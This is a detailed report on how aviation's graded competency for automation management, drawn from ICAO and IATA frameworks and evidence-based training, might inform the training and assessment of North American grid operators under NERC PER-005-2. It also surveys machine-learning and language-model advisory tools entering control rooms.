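# Automation management as a graded competency: what pilot training offers grid operators

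## Pilots, grid operators and the automation they supervise

In many countries, instructors grade airline pilots on how well they manage automation. They treat this as a competency, an observable dimension of performance that helps predict how a pilot will do across many tasks. North American grid operators also spend their shifts supervising automation. The training standard PER-005-2 requires their employers to verify that they can perform a list of real-time tasks, but no rule requires anyone to grade how well they supervise the software. Whether grid operators should have a similar graded competency has become a more practical question since 2024, because utilities and laboratories are now testing software that recommends what an operator should do next.

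Different institutions govern pilots and grid operators. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets international standards, which national regulators put into law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation safety in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, has no legal power over pilots but publishes training guidance that many airlines follow. On the grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes and enforces mandatory standards for the bulk power system, which includes large generators and high-voltage lines but not the local wires that reach homes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, oversees NERC and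 must approve its standards before they become binding in the United States.

### The airline crew

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold or change heading, altitude and vertical path, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The crew enters the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds into the flight management system, a computer that calculates a path to the destination. It can supply the autopilot and autothrottle with targets for most of the flight.

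These systems run in modes, which determine what quantity the system controls. In one vertical mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent. In another, it raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen speed, and the rate of descent varies. Pilots select some modes with a button, while others engage automatically, for instance when the aircraft nears a preset altitude. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows which modes are active and which are waiting to engage. Much of the skill lies in reading that strip, comparing it with what the aircraft is doing, and stepping in when the two disagree.

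Two pilots split the work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the automation. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio, watches both the aircraft and the other pilot, and speaks up about any deviation. The captain and first officer commonly swap roles between flights, so each must be good at both. Many airlines also require crews to call out mode changes, which an instructor can listen for.

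### The grid control room

A system operator works in a control room and operates the bulk power system, or directs its operation, in real time. Some system operators work for transmission companies and order the switching of lines. Others balance generation against demand across an area. Reliability coordinators oversee a wider region and have final authority over reliability. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States at about 140. In several regions, a single organisation runs both the grid and the wholesale electricity market. Examples include the California ISO, ISO New England, PJM (in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) and ERCOT (in most of Texas).

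The operator's main tool is the energy management system, a suite of programs in which each part depends on the one before. Measurements of voltage, power flow and switch position arrive every few seconds. Some are missing, late or wrong, so a program known as the state estimator looks for the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the readings at once. The usual method is to find the state x that minimises

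J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measured value, hᵢ(x) is the value the network model gives for that measurement, and σᵢ is the expected error of the instrument. Accurate meters therefore count for more, and a reading that sits far from its fitted value becomes suspect. Contingency analysis takes the estimated state and calculates what would happen if a given line or generator failed. At the California ISO this analysis runs every five minutes, according to Phipps, in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*, so that when a wildfire takes out a line, operators soon see which failure would hurt most next. The dependence has a cost. If the network model has a breaker open that is in fact closed, the contingency results can be wrong too, and they will look as tidy as ever.

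Automatic generation control works on a faster cycle. Every few seconds it computes the area control error from two differences, one between actual and scheduled power exchange with neighbouring areas and the other between actual frequency and its target, normally 60 hertz. It then signals generators to raise or lower their output. It is the closest equivalent to an autopilot in the control room because it acts while the operator monitors it. Market software also acts, dispatching generators at short intervals, and Phipps says improvements to it have reduced the need for manual intervention in California.

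Most of the other programs are decision-support tools, which forecast, warn or recommend but leave the decision to the operator. Forecasts of demand, wind and solar output shape how much generation the operator keeps ready. Alarms report equipment that has tripped or drifted out of limits, sometimes far faster than anyone can read them. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. Kroposki, who directs a power systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), describes the operator's reasoning with a model from the psychologist Gary Klein. When an alarm or a contingency result comes up, the operator recalls a similar case, checks the idea it suggests with a study or simulation, and then changes the dispatch or issues an instruction.

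### How supervision fails

Human factors researchers use three terms for problems that arise when people work with automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of looking and thinking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that trigger no alert. *Complacency* is too little checking of automation that has nearly always worked, and it tends to be worst when people have other tasks. *Loss of the system picture*, or being out of the loop, happens to people who have been watching instead of acting. They no longer know what state the system is in and need time to work it out before they can take over.

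These failures have caused harm in both industries. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco with the autothrottle in a mode that no longer controlled speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had unintentionally caused this and that the crew did not adequately monitor the airspeed as it fell. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without its operators knowing. For more than an hour, they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was operating normally, while lines began to fail. The joint US-Canadian investigation found that an analyst at the regional reliability coordinator had switched off the state estimator's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. The blackout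 that followed affected about 50 million people.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. An operator who ignored every recommendation would avoid bad advice but also lose the good. Appropriate reliance is much harder to show in an exercise than always following or always ignoring the tool, because the operator has to tell good advice from bad.

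### Machine learning in control rooms, 2025 and 2026

Some grid operators have long supervised machine-learning tools. ISO New England has used neural networks to forecast demand up to seven days ahead for more than 20 years. In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, Zheng (2025), the organisation's chief technologist, calls load forecasting the most successful application of AI in grid operations and gives ISO New England's error goals as 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. AEMO's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* reports that most of the six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States that met in September 2024 were also exploring AI for forecasting.

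The newer forecasting tools cover things that hardly mattered to the grid a decade ago. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that forecasts the charge held in the Texas grid's batteries and another that forecasts demand from large flexible loads. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Operators most need to know how far to trust a forecast when the weather is extreme. By Kroposki's figures, demand in Texas reached 69 gigawatts during the February 2021 cold, compared with a typical winter peak of 57, and a model trained on past winters has few such days in its training data.

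Other tools give warnings. ISO New England has built one that uses the weather forecast to estimate the probability that each transmission line will fail, and alerts operators to lines at elevated risk. It also feeds a calculation of how one failure might spread to others. An operator cannot judge the tool by a single outcome, because a line with a 20% chance of failing will usually stay up. Somebody has to track the accuracy of its estimates over many storms, and the operator has to know the results.

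Language models have come closest to daily grid operations in handling planned outages. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, the California ISO receives more than 500 generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it now uses a tool named Genie in production. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, checking how each outage has been modelled, its likely effect on the market and its resemblance to past outages. Reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that sells Genie, and the figures measure speed, whereas the rate of errors and how often reviewers notice them would matter more here. Khuhro also describes the setting as a live control room, although vetting the next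 day's outages is closer to planning than to real-time operation. Another part of the system does monitor critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* likewise describes recommendations that reach system operators in real time as they process requests.

Alarms are the other main target. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research with utilities, offers a test version of aLLarMa, a tool that lets operators ask about alarm and network data in plain English. It gives novices longer explanations than it gives experts. In a March 2026 webinar, EPRI (2026) presented a new feature, basic suggested actions, which moves the tool from summarising alarms towards advising on them. EPRI states that its guardrails eliminate hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language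 models produce. This is a developer's claim, so an operator would be wise to keep the raw alarm list open.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies goes further with SEA-IT, an alarm tool from its eGridGPT project. In the sequence that Kroposki illustrates, the tool proposes restarting the communication link when several substations stop sending measurements, rerunning the power flow calculation when lines overload, and redispatching generation when frequency falls. The operator answers each proposal with yes or no. This design strongly encourages automation bias, because agreeing takes one keystroke and checking takes minutes that the operator may not have. By June 2026 the laboratory was running the tool on its own machines. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) still listed serious obstacles to using the tool, including scarce training data, extreme cases that are new to the model,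 and security rules that keep control rooms off cloud services.

Grid organisations remain cautious about this last group of tools. ERCOT treats real-time advice from language models as a future possibility, and Zheng names trustworthiness and cyber security as unsolved problems for generative AI in operations. At PJM, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion more important than ever. The deployed tool that Khan cites reviews applications from new power plants and is not used in the control room. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is nonetheless funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

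The American Public Power Association reports that a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations describes a large volume of new research and new products on the market. How a utility acquires a tool affects how well its operators can supervise it. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, observe that large utilities can build and test their own models, while smaller ones often buy products with the AI already inside. Operators at a small utility may then depend on a model that none of their colleagues built or can explain. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If so, an operator who follows bad advice may never find out what was wrong with it.

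## Competencies and tasks: two ways to say what a person must be able to do

An ability must be written down before anyone can train or check it. Aviation regulators increasingly describe competencies, a small set of abilities that a pilot uses across different situations. North American grid companies list tasks and verify that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. The choice matters when operators use software that gives advice. Telling good advice from bad may be much the same ability whether the advice concerns an alarm, an overloaded line or tomorrow's wind, and a list of separate tasks has no obvious place for that ability.

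### What ICAO means by a competency

The standard definition comes from ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020), which ICAO recommends to its member states but which takes effect only where a state enforces it. A competency is a "dimension of human performance" used "to reliably predict successful performance on the job". People show a competency in their behaviour when they use knowledge, skills and attitudes to carry out a task or activity under specified conditions.

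Prediction matters because nobody can watch a pilot handle every emergency. An instructor sees a few hours in a simulator and has to judge how the pilot will fly over the following months. ICAO's definition is demanding because it requires a competency to predict performance reliably. If an airline trains and grades an ability that turns out to have no bearing on how its pilots fly, that ability is not a competency under the definition, however sensible it sounded. Only data from real operations can show whether an ability qualifies.

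Instructors cannot see judgement or awareness, so ICAO breaks each competency into observable behaviours, which are single actions that an assessor can see or hear. Some, such as asking a colleague to confirm an instruction, are easy to spot. Monitoring is much harder to observe. ICAO defines it as the cognitive process of comparing an actual state with an expected one, and includes it across the competencies instead of making it a separate one. A pilot who is only staring at the instruments and a pilot who understands them look alike until something goes wrong. ICAO therefore lets assessors add an oral assessment, in which they can ask about an action that worried them.

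The distinction between knowledge, skills and attitudes is most useful when someone performs badly. Three pilots may all miss a mode change for different reasons, and each needs different training. One never learned that the mode exists, another knows the mode but scans the display too slowly, and a third has stopped looking because the autopilot has always worked correctly. ICAO treats an attitude as a lasting disposition that a person can nonetheless learn, so training can still help the third pilot.

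Conditions cover the setting and its complexity, the equipment available, and how much help the instructor gives. Early in training, the instructor coaches actively. By the end, the trainee has to perform alone, and a pass earned with prompting does not meet the final standard.

A change of runway shows how a competency differs from a task, a skill and a procedure. Suppose air traffic control assigns a new departure runway while an aircraft is taxiing out. ICAO's list of pilot tasks includes managing changes in performance and departure route, and updating the data in the flight management system. Each is a *task*, with a beginning, an end and a result somebody can check. Working out the new take-off speeds quickly and correctly takes *skill*. The airline's written sequence for who enters the figures and who checks them is a *procedure*, whether or not anybody follows it.

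*Workload management* is a competency. It shows in whether the captain stops the aircraft to make the change or tries to make it on the move, how the two pilots divide the work, and whether they return to the checklist that the radio call interrupted. A medical emergency over the Atlantic would involve quite different tasks but call on the same competency. A calm temperament is a *personality trait*. It probably helps, but instructors grade what a pilot does. ICAO's behaviours for workload management include exercising self-control, which an anxious pilot can do as well as a calm one.

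Tasks and competencies can overlap, but people use them differently. ICAO's task list for the climb includes selecting an appropriate level of automation, and almost the same words appear among the observable behaviours for automation management. Course designers use the task to decide what to include in the training, while instructors use the behaviour to judge the pilot, in the climb or at any other point in the flight. In ICAO's scheme, assessors judge the competency by observing how the pilot performs tasks.

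ICAO gives two reasons not to rely on tasks alone. If every task needs its own objective and test, the programme grows with the job, and in a complex or fast-changing job nobody can teach and test everything. A trainee may also perform each task well in isolation but do the job poorly, because tasks on the job overlap and interrupt each other. Both points seem right, but the competency-based alternative assumes that competencies transfer from one situation to another. ICAO presents this transfer as the concept underlying the method. If a pilot manages workload well during a runway change but badly during an engine fire, a single grade for workload management is misleading.

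### From repeated manoeuvres to evidence-based training

Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly, often every six months, for recurrent training and checks. For decades they flew much the same manoeuvres each time, such as an engine failure at take-off followed by an approach on the remaining engine. ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (Doc 9995, 2013) traces this pattern largely to accidents involving early jets. The assumption was that pilots who rehearsed the worst events often enough would cope with them.

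That works for events somebody has foreseen. Modern airliners seldom fail in the old ways, and their accidents increasingly come from combinations of events that no syllabus covers. ICAO attributes this to the complexity and high reliability of the aviation system, which make it impossible to foresee every scenario. A pilot who knows what is coming in a fixed check can also prepare for it. The check then measures rehearsal as much as ability, and the pilot gets no practice at working out what is wrong.

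Better data made another approach possible, evidence-based training (EBT). Over about 20 years, airlines had accumulated recordings from their aircraft, safety reports from crews and notes from cockpit observers on normal flights. Together with accident records, these showed which threats and errors pilots actually meet. Training results showed that pilots' needs varied considerably by manoeuvre and aircraft generation, so one fixed programme could hardly suit a 1970s jet and a modern airliner equally well. An initiative led by IATA used this material to develop EBT, which ICAO added to its training procedures in 2013.

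An EBT module starts with an evaluation, in which the crew flies a realistic scenario while the instructor looks for strengths and weaknesses. The pilots then practise manoeuvres that still need repetition, and finally fly further scenarios as training. EBT therefore keeps some of the old drills but changes the purpose of simulator time. Under ICAO's approach, instructors must still establish that a pilot is competent, but they then switch from testing to teaching, because people learn better when they are not being tested.

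The evidence behind evidence-based training (EBT) mainly concerns what pilots should practise and how often, including which kinds of error occur in which aircraft. Evidence that crews trained this way have fewer accidents would be a separate matter, and much harder to collect because accidents are so rare.

Regulators adopted competency-based training gradually. IATA's *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System* dates its start to 2006, with the multi-crew pilot licence, the first licence designed around competencies. After 2013, the United Arab Emirates and other countries accepted EBT in place of traditional recurrent training. Australia brought competency-based standards into its flight crew qualifications in 2014, and the European Commission adopted basic EBT rules in December 2020. Under ICAO's procedures, EBT remains optional for airlines.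 IATA writes that experience has shown competency-based training to be better than training by tasks or hours, but this is an advocate's judgement, since IATA helped design the method and promotes it.

### The nine competencies and what they are for

The pilot competencies were developed alongside EBT between 2008 and 2013. IATA counts nine, while ICAO lists eight and treats the ninth, application of knowledge, as underpinning the rest. The table paraphrases each one and gives one behaviour an instructor might look for.

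| Competency | What the pilot does | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Application of knowledge | Recalls, updates and uses relevant knowledge | Explains how two aircraft systems affect each other |
| Application of procedures and compliance with regulations | Finds the right procedure and applies it | Departs from a standard procedure only when that is safer |
| Communication | Gets messages across in normal and abnormal situations | Checks that the listener has understood |
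| Automation management | Controls the flight path through automation | Notices when a mode changes by itself |
| Manual flight path management | Controls the flight path by hand | Holds the path despite distractions |
| Leadership and teamwork | Works with others towards a shared purpose | Takes account of a colleague's suggestion |
| Problem-solving and decision-making | Spots problems early, reduces them and decides | Revises a decision when circumstances change |
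| Situation awareness and management of information | Understands what is happening and what will follow | Checks incoming information for gross errors |
| Workload management | Keeps capacity in hand by ordering and sharing work | Recovers after an interruption |

Only two of the nine competencies concern the physical control of an aircraft. Most of the others would make sense in a hospital or a grid control room with little rewording. The list also combines what airlines used to call technical and non-technical skills, which they often taught in separate courses. A pilot supervising an autopilot needs both, because reading a mode correctly requires knowledge of the system, and telling the captain that it is the wrong mode requires communication and teamwork.

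Aviation trainers use a model called threat and error management, which assumes that things go wrong on ordinary flights and that crews spend much of their time dealing with them. A *threat* is something outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex, such as a thunderstorm or a controller's mistake. An *error* is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or their airline intended. If nobody catches it, an error can put the aircraft in an *undesired state*, such as too fast, too low or lined up with the wrong runway. The crew can still recover from an undesired state, but not once the aircraft has run off the runway.

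In this model, the competencies are countermeasures that crews use to anticipate threats, catch errors and get out of undesired states. ICAO groups them into planning, execution and review, and cites training and checking observations suggesting that up to 70% of crew activity may be countermeasures. Managing the automation well is one of these countermeasures. Automation can also be involved at every stage. A malfunctioning autopilot is a threat, a wrong mode selection is an error, and an aircraft flying with the automation wrongly configured is in an undesired state.

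One of ICAO's examples shows why the stages matter. A crew selects the wrong approach in the flight management computer and notices the error before the final descent. Both pilots then start reprogramming the computer, although they could have chosen a simple heading mode or flown the path by hand. While they type, the aircraft crosses the line it should have followed to the runway and starts its descent late, and the approach becomes unstable. By then, getting the aircraft back under control matters more than correcting the entry. An instructor who recorded only whether the pilots had found the wrong entry would have marked them as successful.

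The same terms fit a control room fairly easily. A wrong recommendation from an alarm tool would be a threat, because it arises outside the operator's influence. Accepting it would be an error, and a line left overloaded as a result would be an undesired state. The operator would then repeat the pilots' mistake by spending ten minutes working out why the tool was wrong while the line was still overloaded.

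### Fitting the framework to a job

ICAO's frameworks are generic, so a training organisation has to adapt them before use. Designers begin with a training specification that sets out the purpose of the course, the tasks, the equipment and the applicable rules. They then choose the competencies. ICAO expects most organisations to keep almost the whole list and to have a clear reason for adding or removing a competency. Next, designers select the behaviours that suit their operation and reword them where necessary.

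Assessors cannot decide whether somebody has passed from a behaviour alone, so designers add a standard and the conditions in which the person must meet it. ICAO calls the combination a performance criterion. For the behaviour of checking information for gross errors, an airline might require a pilot to compare the take-off weight on the load sheet with the figure in the flight management system. The standard would come from the airline's manual, which might require both pilots to check the figure before take-off. The conditions might be a late change of load, time pressure and no prompting from the instructor. Two airlines could use the same behaviour but have quite different criteria.

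ICAO also wants assessors to observe a competency several times and in several contexts, to see the person use all the required competencies together, and to reach the same conclusion as other assessors about the same performance. To help, designers write an evidence guide with practical examples of what an assessor should expect to see for each criterion. Meeting these requirements in practice takes time and money.

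ICAO has also written competency frameworks for other jobs, including air traffic controllers, flight dispatchers and the technicians who maintain air traffic electronics. In some respects, controllers' work is more like a grid operator's than a pilot's is, because controllers sit in a control room, monitor a system they do not physically touch and give instructions to others. The competency approach is optional for controllers and technicians. An airline adapts a list that an international body has already agreed, but the grid has no such generic framework, so a utility would first have to write one or persuade its industry to do so.

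### PER-005-2, requirement by requirement

The main North American training rule is NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2), which grew out of recommendations made after the 2003 blackout. FERC approved the first version in 2010. *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (FERC, 2014) approved the second, which replaced the first and covers more kinds of staff. Companies had until July 2016, about two years, to prepare.

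PER-005-2 appears to still be in force in late 2026. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, regularly notifies companies of what is about to take effect. Its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter April 2026* (2026) lists new standards on cyber security, system models and planning for extreme temperatures, and its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) adds one on communications between control centres. Neither letter lists a new training standard.

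The first requirement (R1) applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators, and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. Each must use a systematic approach to training, starting with a list of its reliability-related tasks, which are the real-time tasks at that company that matter to the reliability of the bulk system. The company chooses its own method for drawing up the list but must define and document it. It must then build training materials from the list and deliver the training. Every calendar year, it must review the list and evaluate the whole programme. The second requirement (R2) places the same duties on companies that own transmission lines and have staff who can act independently to operate them in real time.

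NERC describes a systematic approach to training as one that identifies the skills and knowledge a task requires, determines what training would supply them, checks whether the learner can perform the task acceptably, and evaluates whether the training worked. ICAO counts this approach among the predecessors of its own method, competency-based training, and both bodies cite the same design sequence of analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The two industries diverged on what to assess at the end of that sequence.

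**Verification (R3).** Each company must verify, "at least once", that each of these operators can perform every reliability-related task assigned to them. If the company adds or modifies a task, it has six months to verify everyone who performs it. Acceptable evidence includes a supervisor's check sheet with the operator's name, the date and the task, or the results of a learning assessment. This is the only one of the six requirements that NERC gives a high risk rating.

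Under this rule, an operator verified in 2016 on a task that has not changed since may therefore never face another check on it. Many companies surely do more, but R3 does not require it. NERC grades the seriousness of a violation mainly by the share of staff the company failed to verify, and does not consider how well anyone performed. Verifying between 90% and 100% of staff is a moderate violation, between 70% and 90% a high one, and below 70% a severe one.

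**Simulator training (R4).** Some grid limits are so important that exceeding them could cause instability or cascading failures over a wide area. Companies that control equipment subject to such limits, or have set up protection systems or operating guides to deal with violations of them, must train their operators for emergencies using a simulator or similar technology that replicates how the bulk system behaves. An earlier minimum of 32 hours of emergency training was removed because a systematic analysis was expected to give each company the right number. R4 requires companies to provide the training and record who completed it. It does not require them to grade performance in the simulator, although that is where an assessor could most easily watch an operator deal with a faulty tool.

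**Support staff and generation dispatchers (R5 and R6).** Companies must also train staff who support real-time operations, including those who plan outages and calculate operating limits, in how their work affects the real-time tasks. A similar rule covers dispatchers at central offices who turn grid operators' instructions into orders for several power plants. R3 covers neither group, so nobody has to verify that these people can do particular tasks. If the California ISO staff who vet outages with Genie, a language-model tool, count as support staff, the rule requires that they be trained but not that anyone check what they can do.

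NERC's guidance on writing task standards is more flexible than the requirements might suggest. A standard should use "measurable or observable terms", and may concern how quickly, accurately or well somebody performs the task. In one of NERC's examples, a transmission line has exceeded its operating limit and the operator must apply the correct procedure to bring the loading back within limits. An assessor can check the loading against a number. In another, the operator must make sure that a request to schedule power across the grid has all the transmission rights it needs. That standard has no number, but an assessor can still see whether the operator met it.

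Both examples measure the outcome of the task, so neither would distinguish an operator who solved the overload by understanding it from one who accepted a tool's recommendation that happened to be correct. A company could write a standard that makes this distinction, for instance by requiring the operator to confirm a recommendation with a separate study before acting. But it would need a similar requirement for every task where a tool gives advice.

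New software creates another problem, because the six-month rule depends on changes to tasks. Suppose a control room installs a tool that recommends how to relieve overloaded lines. The company might decide that this modifies the task, in which case it has to verify its operators again, or that only the means have changed. The standard leaves that judgement to the company's own method. A supplier may later retrain the model behind the tool, making it better in summer and worse in storms, while the wording of the task stays the same. Operators would then be supervising a different tool, but R3 would not require a new check. The annual evaluation of the training programme might catch the change if someone looked for it.

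### Certificates and the European rules

Operators in the main real-time roles also need a personal certificate. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, PER-003-2, requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to fill these roles with people who hold the appropriate certificate. FERC approved this version in November 2018, and it too is absent from the 2026 notices of new standards. Someone without a certificate may perform the tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility.

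The standard's "areas of competency" are subjects, so the term can mislead a reader who comes from aviation. A reliability coordinator needs eight, including voltage control, emergency operations and balancing supply with demand. A transmission operator needs five and a balancing authority four. Candidates show minimum competency by passing a computer-based, multiple-choice examination, which can establish whether a person knows what to do when voltage falls, but not whether they would notice a bad measurement during a busy night shift.

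A certificate lasts three years, and operators usually keep it by completing continuing education. For the highest certificate, NERC's certification programme has set 200 hours over that period, some of them in simulations. These hours are evidence that an operator attended and completed the courses. Aviation moved towards competencies partly because regulators and airlines had come to doubt how much they could tell about performance from hours of training.

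European rules come a little closer to the aviation model. Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 requires each transmission company to run an initial training programme that leads to certification, followed by continuing training. Staff train on the job under an experienced colleague and off the job in a simulated control room. The company sets the level of competence its operators must reach, formally assesses them, and certifies them for up to five years. The compulsory topics include the use of control-room systems and behavioural skills, with particular attention to stress and to how people act in critical situations. This shows that a grid regulator can make behaviour a compulsory part of operator training. However, the regulation does not divide behavioural skills into observable behaviours or provide a scale for grading them, so two companies could comply while assessing quite different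 things.

### What a task list misses, and what the rule allows

A North American company can easily put the use of a tool on its task list. For example, it might list three tasks that involve advice from software: responding to grouped alarms, relieving an overloaded line and setting reserves from a wind forecast. A supervisor watches an operator do each task on a day when the tool is right. The operator follows the tool every time without checking anything, and the supervisor signs three check sheets. Each signature is accurate, and the company has met its obligation under R3. But nobody has recorded that this operator might accept whatever the software proposes, because no grade covers a person's performance across tasks.

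A competency record would collect the three observations under one heading, so an assessor could see a pattern across alarms, overloads and forecasts. The record would not reveal the problem on its own, since an operator who always agrees with the tool looks excellent as long as the tool is right. But an assessor who had to grade the supervision of tools would have a reason to include a case where the tool was wrong.

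Task lists have strengths, and airlines still use them. A signed check sheet shows a control room manager that a particular person has demonstrated they can restore a particular line, which a good grade for problem-solving does not. Tasks are also easier to audit, because an inspector can compare a list of tasks with a list of names without judging anyone's performance. ICAO uses tasks to design courses and choose behaviours, and EBT retains practice in specific manoeuvres. For grid operators, the realistic proposal is to add a competency to the task list.

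The six requirements of PER-005-2 would allow a company to grade how operators supervise decision-support tools across several tasks and to keep the grades from year to year. Companies choose their own method for identifying tasks and design their own training programmes. Under the guidance, standards can be observable as well as numerical, and learning assessments count as evidence of capability. NERC also lists instructor observations among the things a company may use to evaluate its training programme each year.

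Nothing requires a company to assess competencies, either. It can comply in full by verifying each person on each assigned task, providing simulator training where R4 applies and carrying out its annual reviews. Grades could not replace the task checks, because R3 applies to every assigned task separately. A company that adopted the aviation approach would therefore have to pay for competency assessments in addition to the required checks.

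A company that writes competency-based simulator sessions into its training programme might also take on some regulatory risk, because R1 obliges each company to train its operators according to its own programme. If the company then cancelled the sessions during a busy summer, an auditor could treat this as a failure to deliver the training. A neighbouring company that had never planned such sessions would not face this risk.

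## Managing automation as a pilot competency

Airline pilots typically have automation engaged 90 to 95% of the time, according to IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), so the competency for managing it applies to most of a flight. The competency's official description is just that the pilot "controls the flight path through automation". Six of the 73 observable behaviours in IATA's framework, OB 3.1 to OB 3.6, provide the detail.

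### The six behaviours in the cockpit

**Using suitable systems (OB 3.1).** The pilot uses the guidance and automation that suit the conditions. IATA's example of a failure is selecting the wrong descent mode. On many aircraft the autopilot can hold either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a three-degree slope means descending at about 740 feet a minute. A pilot who wants a steady 740 feet a minute but selects the angle by mistake will notice little difference at first, but the rate of descent will change if the ground speed does. An instructor can see the selection on the mode display and hear whether the pilot announced a different one.

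**Correcting deviations (OB 3.2).** The pilot notices when the aircraft leaves its intended path and corrects it. The FAA's non-binding advisory circular for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), describes a pilot who changes the route in the flight management system and expects a level turn to the right. Instead the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the path by hand. An instructor would see the disconnection and how long it took, and could also hear the other pilot's part in correcting a deviation. On an approach, for example, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high", meaning slightly above the correct slope, and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and return to the slope.

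**Flying efficiently (OB 3.3).** The pilot manages the flight path to get the best operational performance that safety allows. If a crew starts descending too early, the aircraft burns extra fuel flying level at low altitude. If they start too late, they arrive high and fast and may need the speedbrakes. An instructor can judge this from the descent profile and the fuel used.

**Coping with distractions (OB 3.4).** The pilot keeps the automated flight on its path while doing other things. IATA's example is a wrong setting made during a radio call. A controller might clear the aircraft to 6,000 feet and ask a question in the same call, and the pilot dials in 8,000 while answering. The instructor compares the clearance with the altitude the pilot set. Under IATA's model policy for airlines, pilots also avoid secondary tasks within 1,000 feet of levelling off, so an instructor would notice a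 pilot doing paperwork at that point.

**Choosing the level and mode (OB 3.5).** The pilot promptly selects a level and mode of automation that suit the phase of flight and the workload. Airbus distinguishes managed guidance, which follows the path stored in the flight management system, from selected guidance, which follows targets the pilot dials in. IATA's example of a poor choice is a crew using managed guidance on an approach that calls for selected guidance. Timing matters as much as the choice, and the crew in ICAO's example who kept reprogramming the computer would have fallen short on this behaviour.

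Under OB 3.6, the pilot monitors the automation, including modes that engage or change without a command. For example, when an aircraft climbing at a set vertical speed nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot should switch to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off. If it stays in vertical speed mode and neither pilot checks the display, the aircraft climbs past that altitude. A pilot who shows OB 3.6 notices the wrong mode before the aircraft deviates from its path, whereas OB 3.2 concerns the deviation once it has begun.

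An instructor judges OB 3.6 mostly by listening to a pilot's callouts. Airbus tells its pilots to monitor, announce, confirm and understand what the mode display shows. But callouts are imperfect evidence, because a pilot can read a mode aloud without thinking about what it will do. The FAA also reports that crews who call out every mode change sometimes stop when they get busy, which is when a change is easiest to miss. Some airlines therefore ask for callouts only for unexpected changes and those in critical phases, such as an abandoned landing, so silence may be correct at one airline and a fault at another. IATA mentions eye tracking as a possible training device, which would show where a pilot looked but not what they understood.

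Some behaviours are also easier to provoke than others. IATA classifies OB 3.1, 3.4 and 3.5 as behaviours that crews show whenever they follow standard procedures, and OB 3.2 and 3.6 as ones they show only under particular conditions. A pilot can correct a deviation only if one occurs, and can catch a wrong mode only if a mode fails to change as expected. IATA therefore suggests that an instructor may sit in one of the pilots' seats and deliberately make mistakes for the trainee to catch. IATA wants these mistakes to be realistic and not gross, since almost anyone would notice a gross one.

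### Where the competency ends

Automation management is hardest to separate from manual flying. Five of the six automation behaviours have a close counterpart among the seven for manual control, and two of those counterparts, OB 4.2 and 4.4, repeat the wording of OB 3.2 and 3.3 exactly. OB 4.6 and 4.7, which cover using guidance systems and monitoring them for automatic mode changes, are in the manual list because a pilot flying by hand often follows a flight director, a set of display cues that show how to pitch and bank. The only behaviours that don't overlap are the choice of level and mode (OB 3.5) on the automation list and the physical handling of the aircraft (OB 4.1 and 4.3) on the manual list.

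IATA's examples show that misreading the same display in the same way can be graded under different competencies, depending on whether the autopilot or the pilot is flying. If the autopilot stays in vertical speed mode and fails to capture the altitude, a crew that misses this has fallen short on OB 3.6. If a pilot flying by hand follows the flight director through the altitude for the same reason, the lapse comes under OB 4.7.

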